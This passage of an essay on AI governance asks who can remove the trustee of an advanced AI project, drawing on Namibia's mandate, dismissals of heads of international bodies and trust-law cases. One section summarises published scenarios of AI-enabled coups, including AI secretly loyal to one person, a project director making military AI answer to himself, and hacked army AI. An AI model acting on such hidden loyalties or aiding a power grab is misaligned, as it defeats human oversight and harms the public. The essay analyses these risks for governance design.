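South Africa offered evidence that apartheid benefited the inhabitants, but the court's majority refused to hear it. They said South Africa's intentions were irrelevant because the laws were public and restricted people's rights by race. They also turned down South Africa's offer of a plebiscite, the only proposal in the case to ask the beneficiaries what they wanted. South Africa and the court would have supervised the vote together, and the inhabitants could have chosen between South African and UN rule, but not immediate independence.

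On 21 June 1971 the court advised, by 13 votes to two, that South Africa must leave. By 11 to four, it added that UN members must treat South Africa's presence as illegal and do nothing to support it. For example, they could not sign treaties in which South Africa acted on Namibia's behalf. But they should still recognize births, deaths and marriages registered by South African officials, because refusing would hurt only Namibians.

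The two judges who thought South Africa could stay were Gros and Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice of Britain. Fitzmaurice thought the power to supervise a trustee did not include the power to remove one. In his view, the League's Council could comment, persuade and even pester, but not give orders, and the UN could not inherit a power the League never had. He also pointed out that governments had discussed revocation in 1919. British and French ministers objected that nobody would develop a territory they might lose, and the negotiators dropped the idea. After 1945, the same countries put no power of revocation into their new trusteeship agreements either.

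Gros asked why, if the UN had always had this power, nobody had claimed it between 1950 and 1960. Ethiopia and Liberia could have avoided a long and risky lawsuit. The court had also said in 1950 that South Africa could change the territory's status with the UN's consent, but had not mentioned the UN changing it alone.

Both dissenters also criticized the procedure. Fitzmaurice complained that the Assembly had acted as both accuser and judge, and that the court had then refused to examine the evidence. Gros objected that one of the judges, while a diplomat, had helped to draft an earlier Security Council resolution on Namibia.

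Fitzmaurice seems to have the better evidence about what the governments of 1919 intended. But if he was right, South Africa could have broken every duty it owed and kept the territory for as long as it refused to leave, and it is hard to see what would be left of the trust. Fitzmaurice largely accepted this consequence, writing that many rights in international law are imperfect and unenforceable.

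An express power of removal in an AI treaty would avoid this dispute. But Fitzmaurice also argued that no state would knowingly have accepted a mandate on those terms, and a government with a leading AI industry might object to the treaty for the same reason.

### What made South Africa leave

The majority of the International Court of Justice wrote in their opinion on Namibia that calling a situation illegal is only a first step towards ending it. African leaders were meeting in Addis Ababa that week, and in the Organization of African Unity's *Resolution on Namibia* (1971) they called for a special meeting of the Security Council to discuss enforcement.

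The great powers stopped cooperating when it came to enforcement. The United States, Britain and France vetoed a compulsory arms embargo over Namibia in 1975 and again in 1976, and vetoed wider sanctions in 1981. The United States had voted to end the mandate in 1966, when it had almost nothing to lose by doing so, but with sanctions it would have lost trade and a partner against the Soviet Union.

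The South West Africa People's Organization (SWAPO), a Namibian liberation movement founded in 1960, fought its first battle with South African forces in August 1966, less than six weeks after Ethiopia and Liberia lost their case. The war grew after 1975, when neighbouring Angola became independent and gave SWAPO bases. South Africa invaded Angola, and Cuba sent troops to defend the Angolan government.

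In 1978 the Security Council approved a plan for elections in Namibia under UN supervision. South Africa accepted it in principle and then stalled for a decade. From 1981 the United States supported a bargain in which South Africa would leave Namibia if Cuban troops left Angola.

By 1988 there were about 50,000 Cuban soldiers in Angola, some of them close to the Namibian border, and neither side could win without sacrifices it was unwilling to make. The Security Council's 1977 arms embargo, imposed over apartheid at home, made it hard for South Africa to replace lost aircraft. Foreign banks had stopped renewing its loans in 1985, and the US Congress had imposed sanctions in 1986. The Soviet Union also wanted to spend less on distant wars. On 22 December 1988, South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement in New York. SWAPO won the elections in November 1989, and Namibia became independent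 on 21 March 1990.

| What happened | Date | Years until independence |
|---|---|---|
| The court says South Africa must accept UN supervision | July 1950 | 39.7 |
| The Assembly ends the mandate | October 1966 | 23.4 |
| The Security Council's deadline for withdrawal passes | October 1969 | 20.5 |
| The court says South Africa must leave | June 1971 | 18.7 |
| The Security Council approves the plan for elections | September 1978 | 11.5 |
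| South Africa signs the agreement with Angola and Cuba | December 1988 | 1.2 |

The legal decisions alone could not make South Africa leave Namibia. War, cost, sanctions and the bargain over Angola all helped persuade it to go, but because they coincided, nobody can say how much each one mattered. Once South Africa had agreed to leave, the UN removed it in 15 months.

The UN General Assembly and the International Court of Justice could decide who was entitled to govern Namibia, but they could not put that government in office. Their decisions may still have shaped the outcome. No state recognized South Africa's claim to the territory, and the final agreement used the UN's 1978 election plan. Walvis Bay, Namibia's main port, offers a rough comparison. It was never part of the mandate, because Britain had annexed it in 1878. South Africa kept it when the rest of Namibia became independent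 and gave it up only in 1994, as apartheid was ending.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Unlike humanity, Namibians were a people with a movement that could recruit soldiers, negotiate and win an election, so South Africa had a successor that most of them accepted. The UN had appointed itself trustee, but it did little more than supervise the transition and leave. If an assembly dismissed an AI trustee, nobody could hand the technology over to humanity and leave, so somebody would have to keep running it.

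South Africa was also a state with its own army. Most AI trustees today are companies or charities, and police could remove their directors if the government wanted them gone. The comparison is much closer if a government takes the trustee's side, or is itself the trustee.

South Africa held land, which cannot be copied or moved abroad. The delay led to many deaths, and foreign companies took out many diamonds, but Namibians still had a country to govern in 1990. If AI can speed up its own development as much as Scher and colleagues fear, a trustee who stayed even two years after his dismissal might leave his successor nothing that people could still control.

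## Why heads of international organizations have been removed

South Africa had clearly broken its trust before anyone voted to dismiss it. An international AI body would probably have one person in charge, like the Director-General in Scher and colleagues' draft, and states with the power to dismiss that person might do so merely because he or she had annoyed a powerful government. Governments have been forcing out the heads of international organizations since the 1950s, often for reasons that had little to do with misconduct.

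### José Bustani and the chemical weapons inspectors

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects sites under the treaty that bans those weapons. The member states appointed him in 1997. In May 2000, a year early, they reappointed him by acclamation for a second term due to end in May 2005. The treaty had no procedure for dismissing a Director-General.

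On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked Bustani to resign. The United States accused him of poor financial management, secrecy and destroying staff morale. He stayed, so in March the United States asked the organization's Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence. The motion needed 28 votes, two-thirds of the Council's 41 members, and failed with 17 in favor, five against and 18 abstaining.

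The United States then called a special session of all the member states. On 22 April they voted 48 to seven, with 43 abstentions, to end Bustani's appointment immediately. Fewer than half of the states present had voted to dismiss him. The campaign took 53 days. The only reason in the formal decision was a "lack of confidence" that put the organization at risk.

The United States was paying about 22% of the organization's budget, and Bustani said it had threatened to withhold the money if he stayed. He also said it wanted him gone because he was persuading Iraq to join the treaty. His inspectors could then have gone into Iraq, which would have weakened the case for the war that began in March 2003. American officials said the problem was his management.

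Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. The tribunal hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the Director-General was not a staff member and his dismissal was a political decision. The judges rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232* (2003). They held that ending an official's term early is an administrative decision even if the motives are political.

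The judges also found that the member states had "felt bound" to dismiss Bustani at the insistent request of the United States, and that the states' reasons were extremely vague. They did not rule on the alleged funding threat, because they could decide the case without it. They wrote that letting states dismiss the head of an organization whenever they liked would expose international officials to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had defended himself before an independent and impartial body.

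The judges set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, plus €50,000 for the injury to him. He had asked for €1 million, which he planned to give to the organization's work in developing countries. He did not ask for his job back. The ruling came almost 15 months after the vote, when his successor had already been in office for about a year. It compensated Bustani but did nothing for the people he was supposed to serve, and the United States still got the change of Director-General it had sought.

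### Losing the job without a dismissal

The UN Charter has no procedure for dismissing a Secretary-General either. The Security Council recommends a candidate, any permanent member can veto the choice, and the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General. Trygve Lie of Norway, who took office in 1946, angered the Soviet Union by supporting the defence of South Korea in 1950. That October the Soviets vetoed a second term for him, while the United States threatened to veto anyone else. The General Assembly got around the deadlock by extending his term for three years, by 46 votes to five, with eight abstentions.

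The Soviet government had failed to end Lie's tenure with a veto, but from February 1951 it refused to recognize him as Secretary-General or deal with him. He also lost the confidence of much of his staff by cooperating with American investigators who were looking for communists at the UN. He announced his resignation in November 1952. A permanent member that boycotts the Secretary-General can make the job nearly impossible.

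In November 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the Security Council's other 14 members all voted for him. The American government had campaigned against him since June, when it announced that it would oppose his reappointment because he had been too slow to reform the UN. It had also quarrelled with him over Bosnia, and President Bill Clinton was running for re-election against Republicans who mocked Boutros-Ghali. The United States owed the UN more than $1 billion, and officials argued that Congress would not pay while he stayed. He had no hearing and no appeal, since nobody had formally accused him of anything.

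Michael Lodge, a British lawyer, had run the International Seabed Authority since 2017 when he sought a third term in 2024. Critics accused him of being too close to the mining companies that the Authority regulates, which he denied. The Assembly instead elected Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, by 79 votes to 34. The member states did not have to determine whether the accusation was true, because an election let them act on suspicion or on a preference for Carvalho. An AI trustee could easily face the same accusation if it had to license the companies that want to build the most powerful models.

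### Misconduct at the World Bank and the World Health Organization

The World Bank's executive directors can remove its president at any time without giving a reason. When Paul Wolfowitz became president in 2005, his partner, Shaha Riza, already worked at the Bank. She moved to the US State Department to avoid a conflict of interest, but he arranged for the Bank to give her a promotion and pay rises that took her salary to about $194,000. The details came out in the spring of 2007. The Bank's staff association called on him to resign and several European governments wanted him to leave, while the United States, the largest shareholder, defended him.

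A group of directors found that Wolfowitz had broken the Bank's rules. In May, about six weeks after the scandal became public, he agreed to leave at the end of June. The directors never voted on his removal, and their final statement accepted his assurance that he had acted ethically and in good faith. That face-saving language makes the case hard to classify, but he would almost certainly have stayed if he had not arranged the pay deal.

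Takeshi Kasai ran only the Western Pacific region of the World Health Organization (WHO), but he too owed his position to the votes of governments. In January 2022 the Associated Press reported that staff had accused him of bullying and racist remarks. He denied the allegation of racism. The WHO put him on leave that August, and its investigators found misconduct. The WHO dismissed him in March 2023, after its executive board and the region's member states considered the findings in closed meetings.

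### Karim Khan and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes, and its prosecutor decides whom to investigate. The law professor William Schabas argues in *Lessons from the Karim Khan Affair and Proposals for Reform* (2026) that no other individual in an international organization has as much power. That makes the prosecutor a useful comparison for the head of an AI project. Karim Khan, a British barrister, became prosecutor in 2021 for a single nine-year term. Under the court's treaty, its member states can dismiss a prosecutor only for serious misconduct or a serious breach of duty, and only if an absolute majority (63 of 125) agrees in a secret ballot.

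In May 2024 someone reported to the court's internal watchdog that Khan had harassed a woman who worked directly under him. She declined to make a formal complaint, so the watchdog did not investigate. After the allegations became public that October, Khan denied them and asked for an investigation. The president of the Assembly of States Parties, through which member states oversee the court, brought in the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services. Khan went on leave in May 2025, and the investigators delivered their report in December.

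That report is confidential, but FIDH, a federation of human rights groups, summarizes leaks about it in *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026). According to those leaks, the investigators found evidence that Khan had non-consensual sexual contact with the woman and retaliated against two employees who reported it. Three outside judges then advised the Bureau, the Assembly's 21-state executive committee, on whether the findings amounted to misconduct. They reportedly concluded that the findings did not.

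Lawyers disagree about how strong the evidence had to be. Some think dismissing a prosecutor requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, as a criminal conviction does. Karnavas, in *The ICC at an Inflection Point*, objects that they overlook the difference between staff and an elected official.

On 1 April 2026 the Bureau voted 15 to 4, with two abstentions, to continue the case anyway, according to The Express Tribune's *ICC moves ahead with disciplinary proceedings against chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026). In June it suspended Khan and sent the case to the full Assembly.

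The governance scholar Ezequiel Jimenez Martinez and the law professor Sergey Vasiliev criticized this procedure in *Removing the ICC Prosecutor?* (2026). They objected that the states had changed the disciplinary rules during the case, and that the court's treaty provided no basis for hiring the UN's investigators. They also thought the Bureau needed very good legal reasons to overrule judges it had chosen itself. FIDH answers that the judges' role was always advisory and that the rules clearly allowed the Bureau to disagree with them.

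Member states met in New York on 24 July. Khan could not attend, and the Trump administration had barred him from entering the United States anyway, according to the ABA Journal's *Top prosecutor for International Criminal Court ousted following sexual misconduct investigation*. Just Security's *The Court That Removed Its Own Prosecutor* reports that the member states dismissed him by 82 votes to 13, with 15 abstentions.

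Experts had disagreed about the votes required. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev thought the Assembly first needed a two-thirds majority of those voting to find serious misconduct, and then 63 votes to remove him. FIDH described only the 63-vote requirement. The 82 yes votes met both requirements, since they exceeded 63 and made up 86% of the 95 yes and no votes.

The states had also restored the voting rights of seven members that had not paid their dues, according to the transcript of the opening meeting in the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*. This could not have changed the result, since even if all seven voted against Khan, 75 other states did too. Bustani's opponents would have failed under this court's rule, because their 48 votes were well short of an absolute majority of the OPCW's members.

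#### Whether politics decided the vote

In 2024 Khan obtained arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister over the war in Gaza. The United States, which does not belong to the court, responded by sanctioning 13 court staff, including Khan, according to AsiaOne's *ICC chief prosecutor removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations* (2026). About a week before the vote, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle what he called the court's threat to American sovereignty. The US government then welcomed Khan's dismissal.

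Schabas thinks anger about the Netanyahu warrant was "surely" a factor for some governments on the Bureau. FIDH found no public evidence that the staff who raised the allegations were part of a plot. Both could be right, since a government can have political motives for its vote on a complaint that staff made in good faith.

Middle East Eye named the states on each side of the April vote, which gives some evidence about their motives. Brazil and Slovenia, whose governments had been among Israel's sharper critics, voted to continue the case. South Africa, which has accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice, voted to accept the judges' advice, as did Kenya, Senegal and Sierra Leone. Views about Israel therefore don't neatly explain who wanted Khan removed. Politics would also have changed the outcome in July only if it accounted for about 20 of the 82 votes. That is possible,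 but the simpler explanation is that most governments believed the woman or thought Khan could no longer do the job.

The dismissal did not cancel the warrants, which only the court's judges can withdraw. It may still make the next prosecutor more cautious, whatever the motives of the states that voted for it.

#### Khan's possible challenge and his successor

Khan's lawyer promised to challenge the decision through every available legal mechanism. In mid-August, a ruling by the ILO's tribunal was still only a possibility, according to Schabas. It is unclear whether the tribunal can hear such a case. According to Karnavas, the court's own review of its internal justice system considered the removal of the court's elected officials to be outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. But the OPCW lost when it made a similar argument in Bustani's case.

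If the tribunal hears the case, Khan could argue that he never got the independent hearing that its judges required in 2003. He made written submissions to the judicial panel and the Bureau, but governments overruled the panel, which had reportedly sided with him. Schabas wants judges to establish the facts in future cases before the states vote. The two deputy prosecutors now run the office. The election of a successor is scheduled for December 2027, about 17 months after the dismissal, according to the ICC's *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election*.

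### What the seven cases have in common

| Who, and when they left or lost | Formal rule | Stated ground | Who pushed | Vote | Time taken | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trygve Lie, UN, announced resignation in 1952 | No dismissal procedure | His role in the Korean War | Soviet Union | Veto of a new term, then an extension by 46 to 5 | About two years from the veto | None |
| Boutros Boutros-Ghali, UN, 1996 | No dismissal procedure, but a new term needs the Council's support | Slow reform | United States | 14 to 1 in his favour, with a veto | Five months | None |
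| José Bustani, OPCW, 2002 | No dismissal procedure | Lack of confidence | United States | 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions | 53 days | Damages for unlawful dismissal |
| Paul Wolfowitz, World Bank, 2007 | Directors can remove the president at any time | Conflict of interest | Staff and European governments | None, because he resigned | About six weeks | None sought |
| Takeshi Kasai, WHO, 2023 | The board appoints, with the region's agreement | Misconduct | Staff | Closed meetings | About 14 months from the press report | WHO officials can appeal to the ILO's tribunal |
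| Michael Lodge, Seabed Authority, 2024 | Fixed term, then an election | None required | States that preferred Carvalho | 79 to 34 for his rival | One election | None |
| Karim Khan, International Criminal Court, 2026 | Serious misconduct or breach, and 63 votes | Serious misconduct and breach of duty | Most of the Bureau | 82 to 13, with 15 abstentions | Almost 27 months from the first report | Challenge promised |

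States sometimes dismiss the heads of these bodies for reasons other than breach. Misconduct was the main ground in only three of the seven cases (Wolfowitz, Kasai and Khan). Kasai and Khan were formally dismissed, and Wolfowitz resigned under pressure.

Even these three cases don't show that states would catch an AI trustee who betrayed humanity. Wolfowitz lost his job over his partner's pay, and Kasai and Khan over their treatment of staff. Nobody in the table left because investigators found that he had betrayed the people his organization was supposed to serve. Harassment has a victim who can complain, and investigators know how to look into it. If an AI trustee quietly gave one government better models than it gave others, there might be no one to complain, and experts might disagree about whether it was wrong.

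The United States, a large funder, clearly decided two cases. It led the campaign against Bustani and was alone in vetoing Boutros-Ghali, though in the second case its power came from its veto as well as its money. The Soviet Union's power over Lie came mainly from its permanent seat on the Security Council. The biggest funder doesn't always prevail, and the United States could not save Wolfowitz, partly because European governments together had more votes at the Bank. In Khan's case, the United States wanted the prosecutor removed and he was, but it had no vote and paid no dues to the court. Japan, one of the court's largest contributors, sat on the Bureau and supported the dismissal, but there is no public sign that it used its money as a threat.

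Boutros-Ghali and Lodge lost their jobs because states refused them another term. The Soviets tried to do the same to Lie and failed only because the General Assembly extended his term. Refusing to renew a term requires no investigation or stated reason, and it leaves the official nothing to appeal. If an AI charter allowed dismissal only for proven breaches but gave the trustee a renewable four-year term, governments could still remove the trustee every four years without proving a breach. A single long term like Khan's prevents this, but states unhappy with a trustee then have to wait years or find misconduct.

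Even with a list of permitted grounds, governments that want a trustee gone for political reasons can accuse him of misconduct, much as the United States accused Bustani of mismanagement. In the cases of Kasai and Khan, unlike Bustani's, investigators gathered evidence before anyone voted on dismissal. That took much longer. Khan had been on leave since May 2025, but the Bureau suspended him only in June 2026, six months after the investigators delivered their report.

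### What fuller data would settle

These are seven of the best-known cases, so the proportions are weak evidence about removals in general. Even in a random sample of seven, finding misconduct in three would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 10% and 82%. This sample also isn't random, because journalists cover a public fight with Washington but may never hear about a director who privately agrees not to seek another term.

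Attempts to remove officials of the criminal court can stay hidden. Schabas says the leading commentary on the court's treaty mentions only one earlier removal case, against the first prosecutor. He says that case came to light only because a wrongfully dismissed employee went to the ILO's tribunal. He also knows of a failed attempt to remove a judge, because he was the judge's lawyer.

The table also leaves out everyone who broke the rules and stayed. It therefore gives no idea of how common failed removals are.

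A better test would cover every head of an international organization since 1945, including those who finished their terms quietly. For each one, researchers would record whether independent investigators found a serious breach and whether a major funder or a state with a veto wanted the person gone. If states act on breaches, heads whom investigators found at fault should usually leave early even when powerful governments support them, and heads with a clean record should usually stay even when a powerful government opposes them. Wolfowitz's case fits the first prediction, but the cases of Bustani and Boutros-Ghali do not fit the second.

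Researchers would have to avoid treating accusations as findings, because a hostile government can make one whenever it needs to. They would also need records of private requests to resign and threats to withhold money, which governments often keep secret for decades. Secret ballots are a harder problem, because archives may never show which states voted to dismiss Khan, and even a complete list would not show why they did.

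## Whether the power to remove becomes the power to control

José Bustani lost his job as head of the chemical weapons inspectorate after the United States, which did not run it, pushed for his removal. Everyone who led it after him knew this. A government that can get officials dismissed may not need to give them orders, because they may do what it wants to keep their jobs. If AI trustees do the same, whoever can remove them has much of their power without most of their duties.

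### How a threat can replace an order

Suppose Ruth's deed lets the protector, Joan, dismiss Carl for any reason and choose his successor.

1. Joan tells Carl that she would like the grandchildren's fund to invest in her son's restaurant.
2. Carl can agree, or he can refuse and lose his position.
3. If he refuses, Joan appoints Dana, after first asking Dana what she thinks of the restaurant.
4. Either way, the restaurant gets the money.
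5. Carl can see all this coming, so he agrees at once and Joan never has to dismiss anyone.
6. Anyone who can bribe or frighten Joan now controls the fund.

Carl doesn't have to be greedy or cowardly for this to work. He may believe that the children are better off with a trustee who gives way over a restaurant than with one who gives way over everything. Outsiders who see that he has kept his job for years may conclude that Joan leaves him alone. With an AI trustee, Joan's role might belong to a president or a council of states, and the favour might be early access to a model that finds flaws in other countries' software.

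The third step is the weak point, because Joan needs a successor willing to break the trust. Judges and tax officials have disagreed for decades about how easily she would find one.

### The Pugachev judgment

Sergei Pugachev, a Russian banker, had a power much like Joan's. After his bank collapsed, he put about $95 million of assets, including a $40 million holiday home in the Caribbean, into five New Zealand trusts. Erskine Chambers' *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank v Pugachev* (2017) recounts that the bank and its liquidator later won a large judgment against him, which they wanted to collect from the trusts. On paper, Pugachev no longer owned the assets and was only the settlor, the protector and one of several possible beneficiaries.

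In October 2017, Mr Justice Birss of the English High Court ruled that Pugachev had owned the trust property all along. The trust deeds let Pugachev dismiss trustees "with or without cause", choose new ones and block any payment. Birss reasoned that Pugachev could keep the property from everyone else, and could replace any trustee who refused to hand it to him with one who would.

A clause in Pugachev's trusts was meant to protect him from his creditors. If a court tried to force him to act against his will, he would cease to be protector and his son Victor would take over. HSF Kramer's *English High Court finds settlor retained beneficial ownership* (2017) explains that Pugachev could then truthfully tell the court he had no power over the trusts. The judge, Birss, refused to accept this argument. A council that controlled an AI trustee through threats could try a similar defence by telling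 a court that it had no say in running the AI.

Pugachev's power to dismiss trustees was not enough by itself. Birss also relied on his being both settlor and beneficiary, and according to HSF Kramer, the result could have been different if the deeds had barred the protector from benefiting. In 2020 the Privy Council took a similar view of a Mr Webb, who could replace the trustees of his trusts and name himself the only beneficiary. According to Boodle Hatfield's *Tangled Webbs*, the court called his rights "indistinguishable from ownership".

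In *Cooper v Pinney* (2024), the Supreme Court of New Zealand considered the position of Marcus Pinney, who had only the power to appoint and remove trustees of his family trust. Raewyn Cooper argued that this power made the trust's property effectively his, so she could claim a share of it. In *Hearing 1 and 2 November Interested Party Submissions* (2023), lawyers on the other side replied that no amount of "worldly realism" could save her case. The judges ruled against her because Pinney's power did not let him take sole control, according to Edmonds Judd's *Supreme Court*, and they gave weight to the courts' ability to supervise trustees. The deed required at least two trustees, according to Lane Neave's *When are trustee rights considered relationship property?* A lower-court judge had disagreed because he thought that choosing the trustees gave Pinney enough control.

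American tax officials have had the same argument about rich people who want to keep property out of their taxable estates without giving up control of it. Under federal regulations, a settlor with an unrestricted power to dismiss the trustee and appoint herself counts as already holding the trustee's powers. In 1979 the Internal Revenue Service extended this to settlors who could only replace one trust company with another. The Tax Court rejected the extension in 1993, in a case about trusts that Helen Wall had set up for her family. The judges reasoned that a trust company that simply obeyed Wall would break its duty to the beneficiaries, and they saw no reason to presume that it would do so. Two years later the agency accepted that a settlor does not hold the trustee's powers if she must choose a replacement who is not a close relative, an employee or someone else under her influence.

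Most of these decisions depend on whom the remover can appoint and whether the remover stands to gain. They are weaker evidence that an AI trustee would resist pressure, because a trust company that loses one client has many others, and Wall could offer it little except fees. A government that dismisses the head of its only AI laboratory can end that person's career, and judges may be unwilling, for national security reasons, to review the dismissal.

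### Poland's Supreme Court

In April 2018 a new Polish law lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, including for those already in office. It affected 27 of the 72 judges, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose constitutional term ran until 2020. Judges could ask the country's president, Andrzej Duda, for more time, but he could refuse without giving reasons and no court could review his answer. Duda also appointed new judges, on the recommendation of a council whose judicial members parliament had recently started to choose. The ruling party therefore had influence over which judges stayed and who replaced the others.

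The government said it was bringing judges into line with the general retirement age, so it did not have to accuse any of the 27 of misconduct. The European Commission took Poland to the EU's Court of Justice, which in October 2018 ordered the government to reinstate the judges while the case continued, about three and a half months after they were forced to retire. Poland complied, and in June 2019 the court ruled that the retirement law violated EU law. The court doubted the government's explanation. It also objected to Duda's discretion over extensions because, as with Joan, a judge who hopes for three more years has a reason to please the person who grants them.

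The ruling protected the judges, but the government still got a new court president without having to remove anyone. When Gersdorf's term ended in 2020, her colleagues put forward five candidates, and Duda chose Małgorzata Manowska, who had won half as many votes as the front-runner.

### Seizing power with AI

Anyone who captures a human institution still depends on the people who work there. Gersdorf came to work on the day her forced retirement took effect, with a crowd of supporters outside, and OpenAI's staff undid a dismissal in 2023 by threatening to leave. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, but AI systems could do the same work and obey one person. AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone, or a few people could have sole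 access to the most capable ones.

Their scenarios are thought experiments about AI that outperforms the best human experts. Most begin with someone who holds a position lawfully.

| Scenario | Who starts it | Lawful steps | Where the law is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal administration | An elected president | Replaces officials with AI that puts presidential orders first, and the courts allow it | Nowhere in the scenario itself |
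| Executive coup | A head of state | Puts all advanced AI under one agency and wins elections with its help | Stages a cyberattack to justify emergency powers, then dissolves the legislature |
| National AI project | Its appointed director | Replaces researchers with AI that answers only to him | Makes military AI secretly loyal to himself and surrounds the White House |
| Hacked army | A president | Restricts the most dangerous capabilities to a few officials, including himself | Hacks the army's AI systems |
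| Private army | A company's chief executive | Automates the company and builds factories and robots | Sends drones to attack officials |

The first two rely on lawful offices until almost the end. Both are extreme versions of what Davidson and colleagues call backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on his own power. They count Poland among the countries where this has happened.

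In all of these scenarios, the person who takes power already has the AI, so none begins with the dismissal of a trustee. But dismissing a trustee would be an easy way to get the AI. If the director of a national project refused to give a president sole access to its best models, the president could replace the director with someone who would agree, possibly without breaking any law.

Later research concentrates on what happens inside governments. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that nobody may be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order. Outsiders may not notice such an order, because contracts often stop AI companies from keeping data on how a government uses their models. In a lecture for the Institute for Law & AI, a former Justice Department lawyer describes the federal bureaucracy as practically ungovernable and expects AI to change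 that. The institute's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* sees significant benefits in a president being able to carry out his programme, but it also treats officials' partial independence as a basic feature of modern government.

Someone from the industry could also capture the remover. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists corporate capture of governance bodies alongside coups. The more sceptical *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. A captured remover would be part of that explanation, since removal is one of the main ways to correct a trustee.

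### Limits on the remover, and what they cost

Letting one body dismiss trustees and another appoint them would weaken Joan's threat. She could still dismiss Carl, but she couldn't promise her son that the next trustee would invest in his restaurant. But she could keep dismissing trustees. If one candidate in five would do as she asked, she would on average reach one at the fifth appointment, and sooner if the dismissals persuaded others to comply. A charter could allow only one dismissal every two years unless a court approved another. If the two bodies disagreed, the delay could leave a laboratory with nobody in charge. Separation also fails if one party controls both bodies, as in the Polish case.

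Another option is to list the grounds for removal, so that Joan cannot dismiss Carl merely for making a lawful decision she dislikes. *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (Briggs and Richards, 2026) describes a related choice about protectors, in a dispute over family trusts worth billions of pounds. The trustees wanted to divide the property between two branches of the family, but they needed the consent of the protectors, who thought the division unfair. Bermuda's Court of Appeal held that the protectors could ask only whether a reasonable trustee could have made the decision, because judging its merits would make them the ultimate decision-makers and not just watchdogs.

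The Privy Council overturned that ruling in March 2026 and endorsed the wider role, according to The Royal Gazette's *Privy Council makes landmark ruling for trust industry*. The case concerned vetoes, and a deed can still say otherwise. But anyone who wants the person who can remove an AI trustee to act only as a watchdog should write that into the charter. A list of permitted grounds for removal would miss unforeseen betrayals, as it would with a court.

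A waiting period gives the trustee time to answer and other people time to notice the attempted removal. In *Re The K Trust Guernsey Judgment 31/2015*, the court found grounds to remove a protector but briefly delayed the order in case she preferred to retire. The remover would also need a power like the Charity Commission's to suspend the trustee during the delay. Mondaq's *Clarity on the scope of a trust protectors responsibilities* describes a court that immediately suspended a protector's powers because his misconduct had put the trust's assets at risk, and removed him later. But a government with a weak case could suspend a trustee for the three months in which he was due to decide whether to release a model, then drop the accusation.

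Someone has to run the AI in the meantime. A caretaker could keep existing systems secure, halt a training run and report accidents, but could not start a larger run, release a new model or change whose instructions the AI follows. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes a Roman office with similar limits on time and purpose. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months to preserve the constitution, not change it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus resolved a military crisis within 16 days and resigned. The limits lasted only as long as other Romans could enforce them. Sulla later held the office with no time limit, and Julius Caesar took it for life.

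A caretaker with narrow powers might be unable to respond to a danger the drafters had not foreseen. Rival laboratories would also keep working while this one paused, which would give them a reason to encourage accusations against the trustee.

The Pugachev case suggests one more limit, barring the remover and its members from taking the trustee's job or profiting from the change. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq advises drafters to give wide powers to an outsider who ideally cannot be a beneficiary. For AI, this could mean barring members of the removing body and their staff from becoming trustees or getting special access to the models. Finding suitable members would be difficult because few people understand AI laboratories well, and many of those who do have worked for a government or company with an interest in the outcome. The bar also would not exclude a stranger who has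 privately promised to obey the remover.

### Which mistake is worse

Some people object that a trustee nobody can remove is the greater danger. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* supports this view, arguing that a formal right to override someone is worthless if nobody can use it in practice. So does the scenario of the national AI project, in which nobody dismissed the director in time and he took over the government. A trustee already controls the AI, whereas someone who gains control of whoever can remove the trustee must still find a willing successor, probably in public.

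People who fear the remover more than the trustee can answer that a trustee who defies dismissal is plainly in breach, as South Africa was in Namibia. But a captured remover may appear to follow the rules throughout, so fewer people would resist it.

Which side is right depends on how likely each mistake is and whether anyone can reverse it. To take invented figures, suppose a trustee nobody can remove has a 10% chance of permanently betraying the trust. Suppose a power of removal would prevent 70% of those betrayals but create an 8% chance that someone captures the remover and takes permanent control. The power would then prevent 7 percentage points of risk and add 8, making the overall risk slightly higher, whereas a chance of capture below 7% would make it lower.

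| Arrangement | The trustee permanently betrays the trust | Someone permanently controls the AI through the remover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can remove the trustee | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| The remover can act at will | 3% | 8% | 11% |
| The same, but others reverse half of the captures | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| Limits on the remover prevent most captures but also some justified removals | 5% | 2% | 7% |

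A power to remove the trustee is worth having if it prevents more permanent betrayals by trustees than it causes permanent captures by those who hold the power. Nobody has good estimates of either. The cases of Bustani and Boutros-Ghali show that a powerful government can get an official replaced for its own reasons, but neither case gave that government permanent control of the organization. Davidson and colleagues think AI could keep the leaders of a coup in power indefinitely. If so, it could do the same for a treacherous trustee, which makes both dangers more serious but doesn't show which is greater.

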